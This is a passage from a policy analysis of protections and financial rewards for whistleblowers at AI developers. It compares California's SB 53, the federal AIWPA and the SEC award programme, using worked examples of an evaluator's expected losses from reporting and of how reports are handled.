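| Double back pay, cash only | $1,114,000 | 100% | $1,114,000 | 50% |
| Double back pay, including equity at its current value | $2,228,000 | 200% | $4,456,000 | 200% |

Doubling the cash roughly makes up for leaving out the equity, as long as the shares don't rise. Gitau and colleagues argue that a remedy worth 20–30% of the actual harm is inadequate. Ordinary back pay could easily be that low. In this example, the AIWPA's double back pay would be that low only if the shares rose about sevenfold, which is possible at a fast-growing AI company but not typical. The problem is therefore more serious under California law than under the federal bill.

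Gitau and colleagues think the AIWPA as written would probably let employees recover vested equity, and perhaps unvested equity too. But courts often treat the value of lost shares as speculative. In *Shah v. Skillz*, a California court held that stock options are not "wages". Gitau and colleagues would amend the bill so that back pay explicitly includes "equity or equity-like compensation". This simple change would help insiders before anyone sues, because they could estimate what they would recover. Congress would still need to say how courts should value shares in a private company, since the method could change the award by millions.

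They also suggest accelerated vesting, which would give a successful whistleblower shares they would otherwise have had to earn over the following years. This could be generous enough to be a reward as well as compensation.

Courts normally subtract what a dismissed employee has earned elsewhere. An evaluator who finds an equally well-paid job after three months has lost about $139,000, not $1,114,000. So employees who can't find comparable work have the largest claims, and a payment covering the past two years may not be enough for them.

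### When the visa ends with the job

Many employees of American AI developers are on visas such as the H-1B, which depends on an employer's sponsorship. After losing the job, an H-1B worker usually has at most 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. Under the AIWPA, an evaluator who complained on the day of the dismissal could not go to federal court until 120 days after those 60 days ended. They could continue the case from abroad, but reinstatement would be worth little without permission to work in the United States. They may also lose years of progress towards permanent residence.

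California forbids some immigration-related retaliation, such as threatening to contact immigration authorities because an employee exercised a right under the Labor Code. But a state cannot extend a federal visa, and the employer doesn't need to make a threat, because losing the job is enough to end the evaluator's immigration status.

Gitau and colleagues propose temporary lawful immigration status, based on an earlier bill, the POWER Act. An employee would have to present credible documentary evidence that they had made a report and that retaliation had put their status at risk. The Department of Homeland Security would then have to let them stay and work for up to two years, and could renew this while their complaint was pending. The employee would therefore have protection before winning the case, when they need it.

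The draft should define retaliation more clearly. It refers to an employer that withdraws or fails to renew a visa petition in response to a report. Federal rules already require employers to notify the immigration authorities when they stop employing an H-1B worker, so a company could argue that it withdrew the petition to comply. Congress could avoid this by tying the temporary status to the dismissal. Some employees would probably file a weak report before a layoff in the hope of staying longer, which is a good reason to keep the requirement for documents.

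### Exclusion from the industry

The evaluator may win in court and then find that no other AI developer will hire them. The AIWPA forbids an employer to "blacklist" a whistleblower, even after the job ends. But it defines an employer as someone who pays the person for work. A rival company that rejects the evaluator's application has never paid them, so the bill probably doesn't cover that company.

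California's Labor Code goes further, entitling an applicant to the job and to lost wages if an employer turned them down for making a report under section 1102.5. This is hard to prove because companies rarely explain why they rejected someone, and each can plausibly say that it found a better candidate. A court also cannot make other companies in the industry trust the applicant.

The evaluator can lose more than a court awards in total. If they leave the industry for a job that pays $250,000, they lose $307,000 a year, or about $3.1 million over ten years. Courts can sometimes award future lost earnings when reinstatement isn't practical, but they are reluctant to estimate losses over a whole career.

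### What retaliation costs the company

LawAI criticises SB 53 for leaving California's penalty for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, when a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for other breaches of the Act. A typical Anthropic engineer earns more than $10,000 in a week. A company with revenue of $500 million a year, the threshold for a large developer, takes in $10,000 in under 11 minutes.

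The gap between the penalties for misconduct and for retaliation gives a company an incentive to retaliate. Suppose a company has misrepresented its compliance with its safety framework, for which the state could fine it $1 million, and an evaluator can prove it. If firing the evaluator would frighten other witnesses into silence, a $10,000 penalty for retaliation would do little to deter the company. The gap was wider in an earlier version of SB 53, which had a maximum fine of $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

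The comparison leaves out the evaluator's own lawsuit, which could cost the company far more than either penalty. The $10,000 goes to the employee, whereas the fines for other breaches go to the state. The $10,000 penalty may not apply to every SB 53 case, because section 1102.5 imposes it only for violations of that section. To claim it, an evaluator who reported a danger that broke no law would have to rely on the same general phrase about Labor Code rights that they would need for the 90-day presumption.

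The AIWPA sets no fines for retaliation. For each violation, Gitau and colleagues propose fining individuals up to $10,000 and organisations up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue, which would be up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. They also propose criminal penalties for individuals who knowingly retaliate, with up to one year in prison, or up to five if the employee had reported a substantial and specific danger. Federal law already makes some retaliation a crime, but only when the person retaliated against had given law enforcement truthful information about a federal offence.

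Gitau and colleagues accept that prosecutors would probably use such a law very rarely. They expect it to deter retaliation anyway, because a manager who would let the company pay a fine might not risk prison. The revenue-based fine seems more useful, since an agency can impose it without proving a crime. But the government should be careful about imposing such a large penalty when the evidence of motive is close. Under the contributing-factor test, a company can lose even when it probably had another good reason for the dismissal. That test is sensible for deciding who pays the evaluator's lost wages, but it is a harsh basis for a $50 million fine.

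### How often complaints succeed

Most people who complain to the government about retaliation don't win. In fiscal year 2012, OSHA settled 405 whistleblower complaints and dismissed 1,665, and complainants withdrew another 565, according to ISHN's *OSHA whistleblower claims* (2013). Settlements were about 15% of those outcomes. OSHA completed 3,649 cases in fiscal year 2023, up from 2,924 in 2018. Nearly three-quarters of the 2023 cases came under the general workplace safety law, while OSHA lists only 114 under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

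The early Sarbanes-Oxley cases are the closest precedent for the AIWPA because they involved skilled employees and the same burdens of proof. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) examined more than 700 decisions from the Act's first three years. Employees won 3.6% of cases at the investigation stage and 6.5% of the appeals that followed. Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, who wrote the whistleblower provision, complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary rather than its listed parent. Congress later extended the Act to subsidiaries. AI developers can also have complicated corporate structures, so the definition of an employer deserves as much attention as the burden of proof.

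California's record looks similar. Senator Smallwood-Cuevas, who wrote the 2023 bill that created the 90-day presumption, said the Labor Commissioner had dismissed just over 90% of retaliation claims, and blamed this largely on the difficulty of proving motive. State employees have a separate process through the State Personnel Board, which accepted four of the 31 complaints it received in 2025.

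Many complaints are weak, many fall outside the statute, and some of the withdrawn ones may have ended in a private settlement or a lawsuit, so a low success rate doesn't show that the law treats good claims badly. An AI evaluator with a good lawyer and written test results would probably do better than average. But the earlier worked example gave the evaluator a 50% chance of recovering everything. With a 15% chance, the expected loss from reporting rises from $267,000 to about $455,000, which is only $80,000 less than with no protection.

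Staffing could make this worse. A Labor Department proposal for fiscal year 2027 would keep 76 OSHA employees, about 67% of the agency's current whistleblower staff, to handle retaliation claims under the workplace safety law, according to JD Supra. AIWPA complaints would fall outside that law, so it is uncertain who would investigate them.

### Whether protection brings more reports

*The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints when state unemployment benefits rose. Higher benefits make losing a job less costly, so the finding supports the claim that people consider what they could lose by speaking up. But a benefit cheque arrives soon after the dismissal and doesn't depend on winning a case, so the finding is better evidence about the effect of reliable money than of a right to sue.

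The evidence for legal protection itself is weaker. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It did not find that employees revealed a larger share of them after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act introduced protection in 2002. This doesn't prove that protection failed, because the study covered only a short period after the law, and the law could have deterred some frauds that employees would otherwise have revealed.

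Survey results from California are also discouraging. The state has long banned retaliation, but among workers who had experienced a violation at work, only 10% reported it to a government agency and 47% told nobody. More than half of those who reported a violation to their employer or an agency said they suffered retaliation. The Senate committee took these figures from a report produced with the California Coalition for Worker Power, which sponsored the 2023 bill and had an interest in showing that existing law was too weak. The survey can't show how many people would have spoken up without any protection.

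*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants played an employer who could break the law, an employee who could report it and a prosecutor who decided whether to investigate. Some employees were unproductive and likely to lose their jobs, so they had a reason to make a false report if it would protect them from dismissal. The experiment compared having no protection with two kinds of law. Under "belief-based" protection, employees only had to claim they believed the employer had broken the law, while "fact-based" protection required the facts to support the report.

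Belief-based protection increased both true and false reports. The false reports made prosecutors less willing to investigate, which weakened the deterrent against breaking the law. Fact-based protection reduced both problems.

This is the most relevant experiment for the information-gathering view, because it measures how officials respond as well as how many people speak up. It probably overstates the risk of false reports at AI companies, because laboratory participants don't risk their reputation in a small industry, and an engineer who can easily find another job has less reason to invent a danger to keep their current one.

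Protection may also have drawbacks inside the company, which Niklas Wallmeier studies in *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*. Managers at an AI developer who find it harder to dismiss safety staff might plausibly hire fewer of them or trust them with less information. A law that protects only safety staff, as SB 53's danger test does, makes this more likely than one that protects everybody.

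### Unfounded reports

False reports do harm even when officials eventually reject them. Suppose an agency receives 20 true reports and 20 false ones and can't tell them apart without an investigation. Each investigation costs $100,000, and confirming a true report is worth $250,000 to the public. An investigation is then worth $125,000 on average, so the agency should investigate. If protection becomes easier to get and the agency instead receives 30 true reports and 70 false ones, the average value falls to $75,000. The agency then does better by investigating none, so the government learns less despite receiving ten more true reports.

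Technical staff can prevent this by recognising weak reports with little effort, and the law can discourage people from making them. The reasonable-belief standards in SB 53 and the AIWPA do not protect an employee who invents a danger, but they usually protect one who is honestly mistaken. These standards lie between the two kinds of protection in the experiment. Requiring the facts to support every report would work badly for AI, where many warnings are forecasts.

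A company can still fire an employee who reports a real concern mainly to save their job, if it proves it would have fired them anyway. If the company warned the evaluator in writing about missed deadlines two months before the report, and had dismissed others for the same reason, it has a good chance of proving this even under the clear-and-convincing standard. If it first complained in writing about deadlines the day after the report, it probably doesn't. The airline procedure also allows the Labor Department to make an employee pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees for a frivolous complaint, but that is too little to deter anyone on an AI engineer's salary.

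## Paying whistleblowers for information

Reward programmes pay whistleblowers a share of the penalty their information brings in, so they can leave an insider better off for speaking, while protection from retaliation can at best leave them no worse off. The AIWPA does not offer a large reward, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes, and SB 53 offers none. But AI insiders can already earn large rewards by reporting securities fraud to the SEC, and Beri and Baker base their proposal for AI on the SEC's programme.

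### From a tip to an award

Suppose an AI developer tells investors that its new model passed its safety tests, and an evaluator knows that it failed. The evaluator could earn an award from the SEC as follows:

1. The evaluator sends the SEC written information about a possible violation of securities law, before the SEC or certain other bodies ask for it.
2. The information is original, which means that it comes from the evaluator's own knowledge or analysis and not just from public sources.
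3. It leads to a successful enforcement action, either because it causes the SEC to open an investigation or because it contributes significantly to an existing one.
4. The SEC obtains more than $1 million in monetary sanctions and posts a notice of the case online. The evaluator then has 90 days to apply for an award.
5. SEC staff review the application and propose a percentage. If the SEC refuses to pay, the evaluator can appeal to a federal court.

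The award is 10–30% of the money the SEC collects, which may be less than the amount it orders the company to pay. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who saved its staff a lot of time but received no payment, because the SEC had collected nothing by the time of the final order. The SEC pays awards from a fund financed by lawbreakers' penalties.

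If the maximum award would be $5 million or less, the SEC presumes that the whistleblower should get the full 30%. It applied that presumption about 90% of the time in fiscal year 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). For larger awards, it looks at how significant the information was and how much the whistleblower helped. It can pay more to people who first used their company's internal channel, and less to those who delayed unreasonably or took part in the wrongdoing.

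A whistleblower can stay anonymous, even to the SEC, by reporting through a lawyer, but must reveal their identity to the agency before it pays. The SEC also removes identifying details, usually including the name of the case, from the award decisions it publishes. A whistleblower can therefore collect a reward without having to reveal their identity to their employer.

Whistleblowers who report earlier can also receive more. In August 2024, two whistleblowers in the same case shared about $98 million, with about $82 million going to the one whose tip prompted the investigation and about $16 million to the one who came forward later. This difference could discourage colleagues from each waiting for somebody else to report, since an evaluator who waits may lose most of the money.

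### What the SEC has paid

The SEC's fiscal year ends on 30 September. The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from the SEC's annual reports, including the *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2023* (2023), and the 2026 figures come from National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Tips | Tips from the same two people | Total awards | People who received awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
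| 2023 | 18,354 | Nearly 7,000 | Nearly $600 million | 68 |
| 2024 | About 24,980 | Over 14,000 | Over $255 million | 47 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | Over $60 million | 48 |
| 2026 | About 26,000 | Unknown | Over $158 million | 65 |

Most of the growth in tips came from the two prolific tipsters. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Payouts to Whistleblowers Plummet Amid Record Surge in Tips* (2023) described a programme strained by its success in attracting tips. Without those two people, however, the 2023 total would have been about 11,400, fewer than the 12,322 that Phillips & Cohen's *SEC's Office of the Whistleblower Has Record-Setting Year* gives for 2022. Tips from everyone else rose clearly only in 2025, to about 15,000.

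The award totals are also erratic because a few large cases dominate them. A single award of almost $279 million made up nearly half of the 2023 total.

The SEC's report gives no reason for the fall in awards to about $60 million in 2025. Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, points to a lean enforcement staff, the closure of some enforcement units and a narrower focus on traditional harm to investors. Awards also follow cases that often began years earlier, which makes the fall harder to explain. The SEC paid whistleblowers about $170 million from its fund that year, presumably because it was still paying awards from previous years.

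The fall alarmed advocates of rewards. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reported that the agency had rejected all 24 claims it decided that quarter. The outlet also relayed warnings that fewer people would come forward. Awards recovered over the rest of the year, and the number of tips hardly changed.

Future awards may still be small, because the SEC is bringing fewer cases. It filed 348 enforcement actions in 2026, down from 784 in 2023, and obtained orders for $1.095 billion, according to National Law Review's *Fewer Cases, Sharper Focus* (2026). Even if whistleblowers had prompted every case and the SEC collected every dollar, the maximum award of 30% would total about $330 million. An insider's evidence of fraud could still lead to a case later. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) warns companies that the time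 limit for securities fraud cases will outlast the current administration.

In 2025 the SEC granted awards to 48 people and refused 275, so about 15% of applicants received one. That rate is only a rough guide to the chances of success, because some applicants' tips had nothing to do with the case they sought an award for.

### How large the reward should be

In *Of Snitches and Riches* (2017), Yehonatan Givati, a law professor at the Hebrew University, studies how a government can deter violations with the smallest possible reward to whistleblowers. Givati argues that the reward should depend on what the violator gains from the violation, what the whistleblower loses by reporting it, and how likely the report is to succeed.

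Invented numbers can illustrate a simplified version of his argument. Suppose a company would gain $10 million by breaking a rule and would pay $50 million if a whistleblower exposed it. Breaking the rule is worthwhile unless the chance of exposure is above 20%. If the penalty is only $20 million, the chance has to be above 50% to deter the company. The government must then persuade more insiders to report, which takes a larger reward. A minor violation can therefore require a larger reward than a serious one, because the law usually punishes it less.

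An employee who cares only about money and expects to lose $300,000 by reporting needs a reward of more than $600,000 if they see a 50% chance of getting it. If they see a 25% chance, the reward must exceed $1.2 million. Givati argues that different people may need different rewards for the same information. A young employee of a start-up, for example, may have more future earnings to lose than a car worker about to retire.

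He complains that the SEC's rules for setting awards reflect none of these factors. That is a little unfair. The rules let the SEC consider hardships a whistleblower has suffered, though they don't tie the award to the whistleblower's losses.

Givati (2016), in *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards*, found that the best reward does not always rise with what the whistleblower stands to lose, although Beri and Baker cite the article for the claim that it does. One plausible explanation is that when whistleblowers stand to lose a great deal by speaking, a reward large enough to attract honest ones would also attract too many dishonest ones. The government might then do better to spend the money on investigators. The article finds that rewards work better than investigators when the risk of false reports is small.

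False reports weaken deterrence when they lead the government to punish companies that obeyed the law. In the example with the $50 million penalty, suppose a company that breaks the rule has a 30% chance of paying it, and a company that obeys has no chance. Breaking the rule adds $15 million to the expected penalty, which is more than the $10 million gain, so the company obeys. But if false reports give a company that obeys a 15% chance of paying, breaking the rule adds only $7.5 million, and the company profits by breaking it.

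Surprisingly, Givati's answer is sometimes to pay more. If a larger reward raises the chance of a penalty to 45% for guilty companies and 20% for innocent ones, breaking the rule adds $12.5 million to the expected penalty, and the company obeys again. This works only if the larger reward brings in many more true reports than successful false ones. It also harms innocent companies, one in five of which would pay $50 million.

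In *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017) present a model in which larger rewards should come with tougher penalties for fraudulent reports, and the legal system must be accurate enough to tell true reports from false ones. They note that fraudulent reports have not been a major problem in several American programmes. With AI, true and false reports may be harder to tell apart because many are forecasts.

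Beri and Baker also say that the reward should always be smaller than the sanction. If a company would pay a $1 million fine and its employee would receive $1.5 million for reporting it, the two could stage a violation and split the extra $500,000. Setting the reward as a percentage of the fine avoids this problem.

This limit is a problem for SB 53, whose maximum fine is $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, an evaluator who loses two years' pay loses $1,114,000, so a reward that covered the loss would exceed the fine. A large developer would probably not damage its reputation to share a small profit with an employee, so a state could perhaps relax the limit, but the state would then need another source of money besides the fine.

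### Evidence that rewards bring in reports

In their study of 216 alleged frauds, Dyck, Morse and Zingales found no clear effect of job protection, but they did find signs that money matters. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). Their share was 41% in health care, compared with 14% in other industries.

Dyck and colleagues attribute the gap to the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the federal government and keep part of what the government recovers, usually 15–25% if the government joins the case. Health care employees can often use the law because the government pays for so much health care. The comparison is suggestive, but health care differs in other ways too. For example, its employees may see more of the bills that reveal a fraud.

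Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, avoid much of this problem by comparing False Claims Act cases with one another. They used appeals court decisions that changed how much whistleblowers could expect to gain. Stronger financial incentives led to more lawsuits and longer government investigations. The government joined a larger share of the suits, and a larger share settled. If the money had mainly attracted weak claims, those shares would probably have fallen.

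This evidence for rewards is stronger than the evidence for bans on retaliation in the previous section. But it concerns fraud against the government, where a court can measure the money lost and a company can repay it. An AI model that could help with a biological weapon may not have caused any loss yet.

Rewards also attract people who have no inside information. Crowell & Moring cites Justice Department figures showing that outsiders known as data miners, who search public records for signs of fraud, have filed nearly half of private False Claims Act suits since 2024. About 38% of the people who received SEC awards in 2024 were outsiders. Outsiders may help law enforcement, but they do little for a government that wants nonpublic safety information. An AI programme could pay only for facts from inside a company, but it would then exclude a skilled outsider who discovers a dangerous capability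 in a released model.

### Whether money displaces moral motives

Most of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample seem to have had moral motives, so a reward could backfire if it made reporting feel like a business deal. Suppose the evaluator values a report at $400,000 for moral reasons, and an expected reward of $60,000 cuts that value by a fifth. The evaluator loses $80,000 of moral motivation and gains $60,000, so the reward makes a report less likely. An expected reward of $180,000 would outweigh the same loss. If rewards do displace moral motivation, small rewards are therefore riskier than large ones.

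In *The Incentives Matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) found some support for this worry. They gave more than 2,000 employees descriptions of misconduct under different legal rules, such as a reward, a duty to report or protection from retaliation, and asked what they would do. In some cases, offering money made participants less likely to say they would report. But the choices were hypothetical, and nobody stood to lose a job or gain a real reward.

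The laboratory experiment by Butler, Serra and Spagnolo used real payments and found that they displaced little of people's non-monetary motivation to report. The prospect of public judgement made people more likely to report when the public was likely to understand the harm, and less likely when it was not. Outsiders may struggle to see why a failed AI test is dangerous, so an AI whistleblower who cannot count on public approval may need the money more.

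An insider who dislikes the idea of payment can choose not to apply for an award. That should protect their own sense of having done right, but colleagues may still suspect that money was the motive.

### What a share of an AI fine would be worth

The simplest proposal for AI is to copy the SEC and pay whistleblowers 10–30% of any fine, so the award depends heavily on the size of the fine. The table shows the awards that would result from the maximum fines under SB 53, Illinois's frontier safety law ($3 million), and an early version of SB 53 ($10 million). The last column assumes a 30% share and, for illustration, a 20% chance that the report leads to the maximum fine.

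| Law | Maximum fine | Award at 10% | Award at 30% | Expected award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 | $60,000 |
| Illinois | $3 million | $300,000 | $900,000 | $180,000 |
| Early version of SB 53 | $10 million | $1 million | $3 million | $600,000 |

An award under SB 53 would be less than the $557,000 a typical Anthropic engineer earns in a year. Under the SEC's rules, the maximum fine for a single violation would not qualify for any award, because fines must exceed $1 million to qualify. California could set a lower threshold, and a company that committed several violations could owe more.

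Illinois's maximum fine would be above the threshold, and an award at the top of the range would exceed one year of that pay but not two.

In the earlier worked example, the evaluator's expected loss from reporting was $534,720 with no protection, and $66,840 with both anonymity and a legal claim that had a 50% chance of full recovery. SB 53's expected award would not cover even the smaller loss. Illinois's would cover the $133,680 loss of an evaluator with only anonymity, but not the $267,360 loss of one with only the legal claim. The $10 million fine would cover all four losses.

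Still, most insiders also care about the danger, so the reward only has to cover the gap between their expected loss and the value they place on reporting. The engineer in the earlier example valued reporting at $50,000 and stayed silent even after protection cut the expected loss to $66,840. An expected award of $60,000 would change that decision, as long as it didn't displace the engineer's moral motives.

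Beri and Baker argue that AI whistleblowers should receive more than 10–30% of the fine, because they may be giving up unusually lucrative careers in a close-knit industry. They make an exception where fines are large enough to provide the extra incentive. But a larger share of a small fine would still be a small reward. Even half of SB 53's maximum fine would be less than one year of the engineer's pay.

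Beri and Baker also recommend sanctions high enough to offset what a company gains by breaking the law. This is the more important recommendation, because a reward can make a company more likely to be fined but can't increase the fine. If a developer gains $10 million by releasing a model in breach of its safety framework, a $1 million fine will not deter it, even if someone is certain to report the violation.

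### Dangers that bring no fine

The SEC's method pays whistleblowers a share of the resulting fine, so it cannot pay anyone for reporting dangers that are legal. This is its most serious weakness as a way of gathering information about AI, because many of the dangers that worried the signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter were legal.

Such a programme could direct attention to the wrong problems. Suppose one engineer reports that a large developer missed a reporting deadline, and another reports that a smaller developer's model gives expert help with a biological weapon. The first engineer might receive an award of $300,000. If the smaller developer has broken no law, the second would receive nothing, although the government needs the second report more.

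Timing causes a similar problem even when a law applies. An evaluator who learns that managers plan an illegal release can warn them, but if they listen, there will be no violation and no award. An evaluator who waits until after the release could earn a share of the fine. Iwasaki's *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* models this choice. In the model, employees offered a moderate reward still report internally if doing so is easy and spares them the personal hardship of reporting externally. Once the reward passes a certain size, most stop reporting internally because they would give up too much money.

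Whistleblower Network News, which favours rewards, reports that a later study by Iwasaki found that reward laws do not discourage internal reporting. The SEC also uses its awards to encourage prompt and internal reporting. In July 2024 it awarded more than $37 million to a whistleblower whose persistent internal reports had led the employer to investigate and turn itself in. In 2025 it reduced eight awards because the whistleblowers had waited too long to report. These rules help when a violation has already begun, but they cannot provide an award to someone who prevented one.

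Some whistleblower reports about AI companies can already bring large awards under laws written for other purposes. The SEC can fine a company far more than $1 million for misleading investors about a safety test. If a developer sold a model to a federal agency and lied about a test that the contract required, the False Claims Act might apply, and the company would have to pay at least three times the government's losses. If those losses were $20 million, the company would owe at least $60 million, and a whistleblower who received 15–25% of $60 million would get $9–15 million.

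Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* describes bills that would pay people who report export control violations, in a programme modelled on the SEC's. The sponsors are concerned about illegal exports of AI chips to China, and the bills would let people who aren't US citizens receive awards. The Justice Department also began a three-year pilot programme in August 2024 that pays for reports of corporate crime, and Cleary Gottlieb notes that it expanded in May 2025. Both programmes are designed to pay for evidence of a violation, so neither would reward a report about a danger that breaks no law.

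### Who should be eligible

Beri and Baker suggest that people who already have strong reasons to find and report wrongdoing, such as auditors, should perhaps not get the same rewards as everyone else. Under a similar SEC rule, compliance and internal audit staff generally cannot earn an award for what they learn in their work, with exceptions such as when they reported the matter internally at least 120 days earlier.

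Copying this rule for AI could be a mistake. A developer's safety evaluators resemble auditors, since the company pays them to look for problems, but they are also the people most likely to know about a dangerous result. Being paid to run tests doesn't give them a reason to contact the government when managers ignore the results. The company could also release the model during the 120-day wait.

Beri and Baker also advise governments to introduce rewards gradually, because a very generous programme might make companies more hostile to other regulation and give them an argument against audits. Lawmakers have little research to draw on. Beri and Baker know of only one other paper devoted to designing whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more theoretical than theirs.

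### Paying without a fine

A government could instead pay a fixed amount for useful information, whether or not anyone broke the law. Software companies already pay outside researchers for finding security flaws, with larger payments for more serious ones. If an agency paid $500,000 for each confirmed report of a serious danger, an evaluator who saw a 50% chance of confirmation would have an expected payment of $250,000, more than four times the expected award under SB 53. If the agency confirmed 20 reports a year, the programme would cost $10 million a year plus staff costs.

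The agency would have to decide which lawful dangers deserved payment, often based on forecasts that experts dispute. It would also need a budget for awards, since there would be no offender to fund them. An engineer who could earn $500,000 by reporting a danger would have a reason not to fix it. The agency could reduce that risk by refusing to pay people who caused or concealed the danger, much as the SEC reduces awards for people who took part in a fraud.

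Another option is to help insiders with their costs instead of paying a reward. AIWI offers defence grants for AI whistleblowers and puts insiders in touch with lawyers, some of whom work for free. In the earlier example of an employee who feared a lawsuit over a contract, the expected cost of speaking was $94,000. A fund that paid the $300,000 legal bill would cut this to $34,000.

A defence fund can pay early, while an award depends on a successful case that may take years. The fund can also help someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, and it is less likely to attract false reports, because people don't profit from having their legal bills paid. But it doesn't replace lost equity, and an insider has to trust that the fund will still have money when the lawsuit comes.

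Ganz and Koch do not recommend rewards in their best-practice guide. They would instead fine companies a share of their revenue for retaliation and, ideally, give the money to the person who suffered it. The payments could be larger than those the SEC usually makes. At the 1% rate in the previous section's example, a dismissed evaluator would receive $50 million.

Such a fine might deter retaliation effectively, but it would be an odd way to pay for information. An evaluator who reported a danger would become rich if their managers fired them but get nothing if the managers fixed the problem. Some employees might try to get fired. The government could keep the deterrent and avoid that incentive by giving the employee only enough of it to cover their losses and using the rest to pay for useful reports, including reports of dangers that break no law.

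## Who receives a report and what they do with it

An insider's report is useful to the government only if an official reads it, understands it, gets any missing evidence and can make the company respond. Suppose the evaluator in the cyberattack example estimates a 90% chance that an official will read the report, a 40% chance that the reader will understand it, a 70% chance that the agency will then get the evidence it needs, and a 50% chance that it will then make the company act. The chance that all four happen is under 13%.

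The evaluator's expected loss was $66,840 with both anonymity and a legal claim. At these odds, reporting is worthwhile only if the evaluator values action at more than about $530,000. If the agency hired an expert who doubled its chance of understanding the report, that figure would halve. Ensuring that someone read every report would lower it by only a tenth. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how doubts about an agency can keep insiders from reporting even if it has never mishandled a report.

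Ganz and Koch cite an AIWI survey in which every respondent from a frontier AI company had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They don't say how many people answered, and a survey by a whistleblower charity probably attracts people who are already worried, but the unanimity is still striking. Low confidence can also sustain itself, because it can discourage people from reporting, and an agency that receives few reports has little reason to hire people who could understand them.

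### Reporting inside the company

Many insiders tell their employer first. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each large developer to give covered employees "a reasonable internal process" for reporting anonymously. Every month, the company must tell the person who reported how its investigation is going and what it has done. The process must therefore let the company reply to someone whose name it doesn't know.

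LawAI favors the monthly updates because they let an employee see when the company's response is inadequate and then go to the authorities. Officers and directors must also see the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter, so managers can't easily keep a concern from the board. But a report that arrives just after a quarterly update may not reach the directors for three months. The company could release the model in question in the meantime, and the Act has no faster procedure for urgent reports.

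The Act doesn't define "reasonable" either. LawAI warns that a company could put its in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company and not to the employee, in charge of the channel. An executive whom employees might want to report could also run it. Ganz and Koch recommend that the board control the channel, independently of executives and the legal team. Directors want the company to succeed too, but they are less likely to have approved the decision an employee is complaining about.

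A company that runs a poor channel also risks little, because SB 53's fines don't cover a failure to provide one.

Outsiders can rarely judge how well these channels work. When AIWI began a campaign in July 2025 for companies to publish their policies on raising concerns, OpenAI was the only one of six leading developers that had done so. None of the six published figures on the reports they received or the outcomes. SB 53 now requires developers to notify covered employees of their rights, but it does not require them to publish their policies or results. The public therefore can't tell whether a company that receives no reports has few problems or has staff who don't trust the channel.

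### How well anonymity works

In the earlier worked example, anonymity cut the chance of identification to 20%, the chance of picking the right person at random from a group of five, but managers don't guess at random. Suppose five evaluators saw the test results and one of them objected to the release at a meeting. If managers think the objector is six times as likely as each of the others to have made the report, they will put the chance that the objector made it at 60%. If they are right, the objector's expected loss without a legal claim is $401,040, three times the figure in the example.

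Opening the internal channel to all staff, not only covered employees, would make it harder to identify who wrote a report, but it would not help much if the report contains a number that only five people have seen. An insider can leave out such details, but this makes the report harder to investigate. With a two-way inbox, the insider can start with a general warning and add details only if the investigator needs them.

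All four whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample who sought anonymity had it at first, but two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it. Both had leaked to publishers, so their cases are a poor guide to how well a government office would protect a source.

### California's two offices

SB 53 protects covered employees who report catastrophic risks to the state's Attorney General, and they can use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and large developers must also send it regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Members of the public can report incidents to the office too. It must review the companies' reports, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

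An evaluator who warns the Office of Emergency Services about a biological-weapon risk may not be protected, because SB 53 does not list that office among the recipients of protected reports about danger. Section 1102.5 would still cover a report of lawbreaking. LawAI calls it unusual to send company reports and employee reports to different offices. This separation makes it harder to compare what a company reports with what its employees know. The Office of Emergency Services may hold a summary that describes a model as low-risk while the Attorney General holds an evaluator's report that contradicts it. The law lets the two offices share these documents but does not require them to.

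California's hotline statute requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review of a call, so LawAI slightly overstates the problem when it says the state's external channels have no requirements for anonymity or confidentiality. The protection is weaker after that review. The Attorney General may pass a covered employee's report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or another state agency, but must first strongly consider risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The risk of exposing the employee is not on that list, although the Act protects employees' confidentiality in the Attorney General's annual reports.

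California is starting to build the expertise to assess these reports. According to Ganz and Koch, the Attorney General's office has announced that it is hiring an AI expert. They suggest that SB 53's most important effect may be to force the state to develop this knowledge. A single expert could recognise a serious report but would struggle to test a frontier model alone.

Neither the Attorney General nor the Office of Emergency Services has a clear power to stop a danger that breaks no law. Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's fines, and the fines require a violation. LawAI finds no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene without a violation, and no clear power for the Office of Emergency Services to make a company change its behaviour. If an evaluator convinces both offices that a smaller developer's model helps people make biological weapons, the offices might be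 able to do little more than warn somebody else.

### Federal agencies and Congress

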